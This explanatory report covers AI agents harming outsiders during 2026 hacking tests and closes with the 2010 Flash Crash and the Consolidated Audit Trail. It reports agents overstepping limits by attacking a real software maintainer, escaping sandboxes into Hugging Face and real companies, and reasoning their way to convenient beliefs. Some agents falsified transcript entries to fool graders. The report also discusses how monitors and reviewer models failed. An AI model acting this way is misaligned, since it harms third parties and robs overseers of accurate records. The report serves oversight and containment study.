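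Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models needed this instruction after alignment training, which is supposed to make them act as intended and respect set limits. The institute had also accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

The agent may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, which could be an excuse for its conduct. Its reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", and according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute could not tell in August how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional. If the agent was simply misinformed, better information should prevent such conduct, but a different remedy would be needed if it disregarded the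 facts.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute. A long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added information to it, and let the model continue from there. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to the model's actions. Separately, the researchers showed the model the same summary and asked whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

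The researchers made up to 16 additions, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the agent was on the real internet. After about four, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions in place. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

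This is fairly strong evidence against an honest mistake. The reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated were also poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks causes it. They say their evidence for that cause is indirect and consists largely of the models' own stated reasoning, which is hard to verify.

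To test whether other models would do the same, the Institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges that could tempt an agent to attack an outsider. The table shows the share of samples in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason given in its reasoning text.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
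|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that doesn't attack because the attack looks difficult may do so once it becomes easier. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of samples.

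Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic agreed with AISI that Mythos 5 had behaved worst of the models compared and that newer models showed far less of this behaviour. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, and the more recent Claude models did so much more often.

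The 100 scenarios cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly true. AISI's caution seems right for now, partly because Anthropic has an obvious interest in people believing that its training improved. A convincing answer would need a test that the newer models do not recognise as a test.

### Four conditions for containment

The incident can be used to test a general argument about why human oversight fails when an agent acts across organisations. On this argument, people can be relied on to contain an agent's actions only if all four of these conditions hold:

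1. The overseer controls a boundary that the agent has to cross before it can do harm.
2. The overseer can see the whole sequence of actions.
3. There is enough time to act between noticing the problem and the harm.
4. The overseer has authority over every system involved.

Once an action passes into another organisation's systems, the overseer will usually lack at least one of these. On this argument, human oversight therefore cannot be relied on to contain cross-domain actions. Passi and Singh's conditions for oversight, described earlier, cover seeing and intervening in time. Control of the boundary and authority over other systems matter mainly when a second organisation is involved.

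AISI controlled the boundary around its own machines but left internet access open, so no agent had to break through it. That was a choice about how to run the test and does not show that such boundaries are impossible to keep. Once the agent was on the internet, the boundary that mattered belonged to the project's maintainer, who decided which changes to accept, and it held. The condition about boundaries therefore looks sound, but the person who controls the boundary need not be the agent's overseer.

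AISI's transcripts contained nearly everything one would want to know about the attack, but nobody read them for three days. Some of the activity was also spread across several transcripts. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these instructions and used them. Someone who read only the transcript of a later run would have seen an agent use an existing account, but not how the account was created.

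Demir saw much less than this, yet he caught the attack, because the submitted code was harmful in itself and a competent reader could discover that without knowing who had sent it or why. The home address disclosed in the office email was different, since an address looks harmless until someone knows where it came from and who is about to receive it. The condition is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it does apply to harms that arise from a combination of steps that each look acceptable on their own.

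How much time people have to respond to an agent's actions depends largely on how the receiving system works, and the agent's overseer has little say in that. A submission on GitHub does nothing until a maintainer accepts it, so Demir had time to run his own tests while the agent argued. Much of what the agent did involved no such wait. It also sent malicious files straight to developers, and one careless click could have been enough to cause harm.

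Authority was split among AISI, GitHub and the maintainer, and it took action by all three to end the activity and clean up after it. AISI could end its agents' runs but could not by itself remove what they had left on GitHub. GitHub could suspend an account, and did so in one case, after which the agent appealed. The maintainer could refuse the code but could not stop the agent from approaching someone else, and the agent considered starting again under a new identity.

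But it took only one of them to prevent the main attack. The agent could not get its code into the project without the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer withheld it. A person can stop a particular harm without authority over every system if they have authority over one step the agent cannot do without and use it well.

The conclusion is therefore weaker than the one the argument started with. AISI's oversight failed to contain the agent, and no single party met all four conditions. The attack still failed, because a maintainer was prepared to say no and a student was suspicious enough to check. Neither was part of the institute's plan for overseeing the test, and it would be unwise to count on both being there next time.

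### How many people it takes to check everything

The institute could have required a person to approve each action before the agent took it. A rough calculation shows why hardly anyone would do this for a long run. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions, not figures from AISI's test.

If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one, an hour of the agent's work takes five hours to review. Keeping up would require five people reviewing without a break. At the same pace, a 34-hour run would contain 20,400 actions and take 170 hours to review.

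Staffing those five seats day and night takes 21 full-time reviewers for one agent, because five seats need 105 eight-hour shifts a week and each reviewer works five. The alternative is to have a single reviewer and make the agent wait, which slows it to 120 actions an hour, a fifth of its normal speed. The 34-hour run then takes just over a week of uninterrupted review.

A reviewer with ten seconds per action barely has time to read it, let alone work out what it means in light of what the agent did an hour earlier. Employers will still be tempted to cut reviews to that length, because two people could then keep up with the agent. Even 30 seconds is optimistic, because it assumes that a reviewer can judge each action on its own.

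The reviewers would also have had very little to find, since AISI identified unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. A person assigned to one run would most likely have spent the whole time approving legitimate steps, and might well have grown as complacent as the safety drivers in Uber's test cars. In a hacking test, the agent is supposed to attack things, so the reviewer also gets used to approving actions that would be alarming anywhere else. The forbidden actions may differ from the permitted ones mainly in whose systems they target.

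Another option is for agents to ask for approval only before important actions. Passi and Singh cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which promised users they were "always in control" because the system asks permission before taking consequential actions. This keeps the number of requests manageable, but somebody or something has to decide which actions are consequential. In AISI's test, opening an account on a public website was a step towards deceiving the maintainer, yet such an action could easily seem too minor to ask about.

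According to Passi and Singh, the deeper problem is that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action. They state a goal, and the agent chooses how to reach it. An approver who sees one step at a time may never be asked about the most important choice. In the July test, that was the choice to look for a way in through somebody else's software, which led to every later step.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards takes just as long, but the reviewer doesn't have to keep pace with the agent. After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, these contained close to four million messages. At 30 seconds per message, reading them all would take roughly 33,000 hours, or about 18 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. For its review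 of the July runs, the institute scanned the transcripts with software and had experts analyse them by hand, which is probably the only practical way to do it.

### Restoring containment

A reasonable reply is that nobody should rely on people checking each action. Engineers can instead isolate an agent, limit its permissions, and monitor it with software. AISI largely agrees. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and changed how it runs them, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of how the institute designs the tests and their environments. AISI was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

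The case for isolation is the strongest because all 19 unsanctioned actions took place on the live internet, and a closed network would have prevented them. It would have done so whether the agent was confused, reckless or engaged in motivated reasoning, which matters because AISI and Anthropic still disagree about what made later models behave better. When it published the October investigation, AISI (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

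Testing without internet access is somewhat less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so the test may underestimate what a model could help them do. As a compromise, if agents need to download tools, the institute can let them fetch files from approved sources but stop them from opening accounts or sending messages. These limits would have blocked the approach to the maintainer and left the intended task possible.

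The agent must not be able to change such limits. Passi and Singh describe a failure in tests of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

Written instructions are weaker than technical limits, but they seem to help. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the explicit order not to attack reduced attacks from every sample to 3 in 25. A 12% failure rate is too high to rely on instructions alone, and Mythos 5 had also tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with flawed instructions. Telling an agent clearly what is out of bounds still makes sense, since it takes almost no effort.

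Automated monitoring reduces the number of actions a person has to review. Suppose that software passes 95% of the 600 actions an hour and sends the other 30 to a person, who can review them in 15 minutes. A single reviewer could then cover four agents, or could spend two minutes on each action and look at what led up to it. The reviewer can catch a dangerous action only if the software includes it in the 5%.

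A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can accept the agent's bad excuses. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor, which checked records after the event, would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as a real loss of oversight. A cruder check might work better. Software can compare the destination of each action with a list of permitted targets, and no argument about whether the maintainer is real will change the result. But someone has to draw up the list, and they can make mistakes, as AISI's mix-up over the instructions shows.

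These measures restore containment mostly by keeping the agent inside one organisation. That suits a hacking test, which doesn't need to involve outsiders, much better than it suits the office agent from the email case, which is useful only if some of its actions reach other organisations' systems.

For those actions, organisations need some arrangement for sharing records when things go wrong. Passi and Singh recommend that companies deploying agents insist on access to the records relevant to an incident, independent review, and clear procedures for reporting failures. AISI and Anthropic agreed on something similar. A few researchers from each could read the full transcripts, a larger group could read redacted versions, and AISI agreed to share the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. They negotiated these terms after the July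 test, and it helped that both wanted to know what had happened.

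## The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's transcript search: tracing actions after the fact

After the UK institute's test, staff could recognise their own agent's work on a public web page. In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI's logs showed that its agents were responsible, but the company did not know it had a reason to check them. That summer, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of stored transcripts to find out whether its agents had broken into anyone's systems during tests.

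### One intrusion, two sets of records

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit one specified weakness in a program. They ran in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that agents stuck on these were especially likely to look for another way to pass. They reached the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplies software packages. There they found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

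The timeline below compares the two companies' evidence. The Hugging Face column draws on the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its online replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, and the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The OpenAI column comes mainly from the technical report. OpenAI's staff reconstructed most of it only after 20 July.

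| Date (2026) | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 7 July | Reconstruction has not yet begun | Two alerts about agents misusing the package service; staff rebuild it and resume testing |
| 8 July | Reconstruction has not yet begun | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 9 July | 3,779 actions, starting at 02:28 in a third party's sandbox | Agents take over a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and use it as a relay |
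| 10 July | 1,135 actions, mainly reconnaissance | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials and shares them with other agents |
| 11 July | 7,677 actions, as the intruder spreads into internal clusters | Agents obtain confidential data at 04:38 and run their first command at 16:07 |
| 12 July | 3,892 actions on the internal network and source code | Agents join Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July | 1,130 actions, until Hugging Face cuts off access | Agents download source code |
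| 16 to 17 July | Company discloses the intrusion; source unknown | Company asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | No new activity | Alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems |
| 20 July | Company confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files |

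The columns do not match perfectly. Hugging Face's replay begins at 02:28 on 9 July in a third party's sandbox, apparently the Modal customer's, but OpenAI says its agents first ran code there at 08:30. The earlier actions may have been failed attempts, or the companies may have counted actions differently.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the compromise. The intruder had spread through the company's clusters over a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response.

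The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. In hours rather than the usual days, Hugging Face reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved, and separated real damage from decoy activity. It still did not know which model had carried out the attack or whose model it was.

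### How the two companies found each other

OpenAI's investigation began with the alert of 19 July, which concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to OpenAI, this activity had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. While following up the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account at an outside storage service where agents had kept files, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Willison (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this reply made OpenAI realise both companies were investigating the same incident.

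Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation. Each of these items would have been fairly weak evidence alone. The agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. The server name might have meant that somebody had hacked OpenAI and was attacking from there. Together, the items make coincidence unlikely. But nobody had designed the two companies' records to fit together, and the match was possible only because the agents had left distinctive items in both. A home address copied into an email, for example, would not identify the system it came from.

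The Decoder reported that OpenAI took a week or more to realise what was happening after the first problematic behaviour. According to OpenAI's later timeline, nine days passed between the agents' first access to confidential Hugging Face data and the match. In the meantime, Hugging Face had filed a complaint with the FBI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

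Hugging Face could not have established that from its own logs. They contained the agents' commands but not the task behind them, and the agents had routed much of their traffic through other people's services. A criminal stealing source code might have left much the same trail. The replay also covers nothing before 9 July, but OpenAI's records show agents in an unrelated workload writing to Hugging Face with exposed credentials on 26 May.

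OpenAI, by contrast, held the transcripts, but on 17 July it was still asking Hugging Face whether it was among the victims. OpenAI needed Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials in its agents' files belonged to a known break-in. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert, but OpenAI left out how much the attribution depended on Hugging Face's answer.

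The two companies' later accounts are also not fully independent of each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page postmortem. This probably made the postmortem more complete, but agreement between the companies' final accounts is weaker confirmation than the match of 20 July, when each company already had its own evidence.

### Seeing the agents without recognising the danger

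Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concludes that companies cannot see enough of what agents do. That was true of Hugging Face, which could see only what reached its own systems. OpenAI's problem was somewhat different, because its staff had seen several warning signs.

Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another in the package service and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator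 access to it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. Incident response leaders did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages.

So people had enough information to stop the tests before the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. More logging would not have helped much if the same people had judged it the same way.

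OpenAI's remedies therefore cover both monitoring and decisions. It is extending the software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

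### An outside look at OpenAI's transcripts

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

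They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and others had passed on parts of them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The delegation chain for a single action at Hugging Face could thus run through several agents before it reached a person, who had only asked for a solution to a test task.

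The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had a way to produce the correct answer but expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it illegitimately. OpenAI had not built such a check.

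This belief gave the agents a reason to falsify the evidence. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs. If they don't, they are hard to reconcile. Readers who saw only OpenAI's report would trust the transcripts too much.

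Parts of the record were missing too. Some agents' environments had been reset, which wiped recent activity from their transcripts, and individual actions had no timestamps until the investigators reconstructed them. The investigators could estimate how much was missing only because the board was a second record of the same events. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

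The outside check did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its safeguards or the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

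### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic describes four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of data to retrieve. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise, so Claude had no list of permitted targets to check when it came across a real company's server.

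| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public source of most Python packages | 15 systems that installed it, and a security company whose database the agent entered with credentials from one of them |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of the fictional target, in four runs | The company, whose user data it downloaded in bulk and some of whose records it deleted |
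| Internal research model | Broke into accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real | Unrelated third parties |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into systems after failing to abort its task | Third parties |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July and has notified everyone affected. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so the owners of the affected systems waited at least about seven months to hear from Anthropic that Claude was responsible.

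Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had favoured this belief in their reasoning despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied on Claude's own words to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because of the shared name and because it could reach the company's systems from the test network.

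### Searching 481 million transcripts

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had an AI agent search them, and it found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while gathering material for METR, so the upcoming outside review was part of the reason the fourth incident was found.

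Anthropic then searched far more widely. It assembled about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and logs of subordinate agents. The search had two stages:

1. An automatic scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
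2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It identified the four known incidents again and found no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan was needed because having Claude read every transcript would have taken a great deal of computing. But about 472 million transcripts received no closer look, so the finding of "no others" depends on how rarely the scan misses a serious incident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scan flags 80% of serious incidents and that Claude recognises 90% of those it reviews. The search then has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of finding a given incident, so if exactly one more exists, Anthropic would still report "no others" 28% of the time. With two more, the figure drops to about 8%, and with three to about 2%. Someone who began by thinking that one further incident and none were equally likely should still put the chance of one at about 22% after the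 search finds nothing. A perfect reviewer would lower this only to about 17%, because the scan would still miss 20% of serious incidents.

The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search with the miss rate in the example would find all four about 27% of the time. The four incidents also resemble one another, since they came from one partner's tests and involved the same kind of misconfiguration. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search.

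The arithmetic also assumes that the filter misses each incident independently, but in practice filters tend to miss whole types of incident. If an agent reaches outside systems through an internal service, as OpenAI's agents did, its transcript might contain few public addresses, and the scan could miss every incident of that type. Finding "no others" would then be strong evidence that no other incidents left an ordinary web address in the transcript, but almost no evidence about the rest.

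If reviewers read a random sample of 100,000 unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, the usual statistical bound would still allow about 3 per 100,000, or some 14,000 across 472 million. A better test would be to plant altered transcripts containing known incidents of many kinds and count how many the search finds. If it found all 100 of 100 planted incidents, its miss rate for incidents like those would probably be below 3%. A second record, such as a log of every connection leaving the test machines, would be better still. Anthropic could then start from the connections and find the matching transcripts, much as Wijk and colleagues started from messages on the board.

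None of these tests would recover a transcript that nobody kept. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the record of the January incident would have been gone by August. The large collection it searched also included many, but not all, of the evaluations unrelated to hacking.

### Models reviewing their own family

Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so it might have accepted their excuses. The PyPI incident is some evidence of this risk, because Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled Anthropic's monitor. The two-stage search did find the incident, so its reviewer was not misled in the same way, at least in a case that Anthropic already knew about. Human reviewers can also make this mistake, as Anthropic's staff did in July when they gave Claude's stated beliefs too much weight.

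Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty at OpenAI. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken part in the attack. The reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not clearly report this as malicious. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no case of lying but were not confident that they would have detected one.

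A model from another developer would be less likely to miss the same things, though it might well miss others. For cases of this kind, the reviewer could also judge the actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. This method would probably catch more incidents of the Mythos 5 type, but the reviewer would lose the context needed to judge actions that look harmless individually.

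Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the most serious case. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. This access matters because METR could not test the claim that there were no other incidents by examining only the four known ones.

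## The 2010 Flash Crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail: one record for a whole market

OpenAI and Hugging Face could match their records because the agents happened to leave the same server name and storage account in both. Tracing US share trades depends less on luck, because every exchange and broker has to report each step of an order to a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), in a form that lets regulators follow the order from firm to firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, proposed the database 20 days after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Prices had collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators needed nearly five months to work out why.

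### The afternoon of 6 May

People trade shares on many competing exchanges, but the E-mini trades on only one, which CME Group runs in Chicago. The E-mini is a futures contract, an agreement on a price now for settlement at a later date. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as protection, because the seller gains if the index falls.

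The two markets move together because of arbitrage. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it tracks, traders buy E-minis and sell the shares until the prices are back in line. By 2010, computers did most of this trading. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long.

Prices had been weak all day because of economic news from Europe, and buyers were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned, according to the regulators' final report as quoted by TraderPlanet. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the selling algorithm fed in orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Posner writes in *SEC/CFTC Report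 on Market Crash* that a sale of that size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

This rule is flawed because volume can rise without new buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 3,600 in the next. High-frequency traders buy them but don't want to keep them, so they trade them among themselves until the volume reaches 80,000. The algorithm now sells 7,200, although no one new wants to hold them. Gary Gensler, who chaired the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said his economists called this "hot potato volume", according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

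Arbitrage carried the fall to the stock exchanges within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was about 9% below where it had started the day. Many automated traders stopped trading, and for some shares the only remaining offers were placeholders at extreme prices that nobody had expected to be accepted. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments before, many at a penny or less, or as high as $100,000.

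At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard in Chicago paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were close to their earlier prices. The Dow had been down nearly 1,000 points but closed down 348, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### Five months of reconstruction

The SEC and the CFTC investigated together. The CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and the final report to 30 September. They had plenty of raw data. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as saying it had analysed data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, along with the best prices for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in every millisecond.

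They lacked a way to join these data for shares. Each exchange kept its own records in its own format. For details about customers, the SEC relied on "electronic blue sheets", named after the blue paper forms they replaced. Blue sheets identify the customer behind a completed trade but leave out orders that the customer changed or cancelled. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining such sources is slow and prone to error. Investigators can link two records automatically only if both contain the same identifying fields; otherwise they must link them by hand.

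Some data also arrived late. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more. Sorting events by when the public feed delivered them would have put many in the wrong order.

Futures trading was easier to reconstruct because every E-mini trade took place on one exchange, which recorded the account behind it. Although the fall began in this better-recorded market, people continued to argue about its cause.

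### A cause that stayed in dispute

The official report put the mutual fund company's sale at the start of the sequence but did not treat it as the only cause. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in his statement *Crash Cart*, "There was no one culprit," though he added that the markets "went into shock" when the algorithm started selling. The report did not name the seller, but news outlets identified it as Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney (2010), the company had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

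CME Group objected as soon as the report came out. It pointed out that the sale made up about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way, and that more than half of the contracts were sold after prices had started to recover. The regulators' own figures support the last point, since the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts before the low. CME had an interest in defending its market, but its objections make it harder to blame the crash on one big seller alone. The 9% figure is the weakest part of its case. If high-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts around, a seller with a small share of the volume could still account for much of the net selling that buyers had to absorb.

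Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used account-level E-mini records from 6 May and the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that these traders did not start the crash but could not be counted on to cushion it. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a study also called *The Flash Crash*, put more emphasis on a breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index.

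In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, and the official report had not mentioned him. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel, so that other traders misjudge how many people want to sell. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May his orders had at times made up 20 to 29% of the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

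The first investigation passed over Sarao, which is not too surprising, because investigators looking for large sellers will probably not pick out a man whose largest orders produced no sales. But his guilty plea did not settle the cause of the crash either. He had switched off his spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed. Prosecutors charged him with manipulating the market, which they could prove from his orders and messages, and they did not have to prove that his trading was necessary for the crash.

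Better records therefore revealed more possible causes of the crash without establishing which mattered most. Nobody can rerun that afternoon's trading without the big sale, or without Sarao, and a list of events is not enough by itself to divide responsibility among causes that acted in combination.

### What the trail records

The SEC's original proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), had two main aims. Regulators would catch manipulation more easily, and they could reconstruct unusual events and find their causes. Each firm that handles an order reports what it did:

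| Stage | Main information reported |
|---|---|
| A broker receives or creates an order | Customer code, the broker's own order number, security, buy or sell, price, quantity, time |
| A firm routes the order elsewhere | Sender, recipient, the number under which the order travels, time |
| The recipient accepts it | The same travelling number, the recipient's own order number, time |
| Someone changes or cancels it | What changed, on whose instruction, time |
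| An exchange or firm executes it | Price, quantity, the orders on each side, time |
| A broker allocates the shares | Which accounts received them, time |

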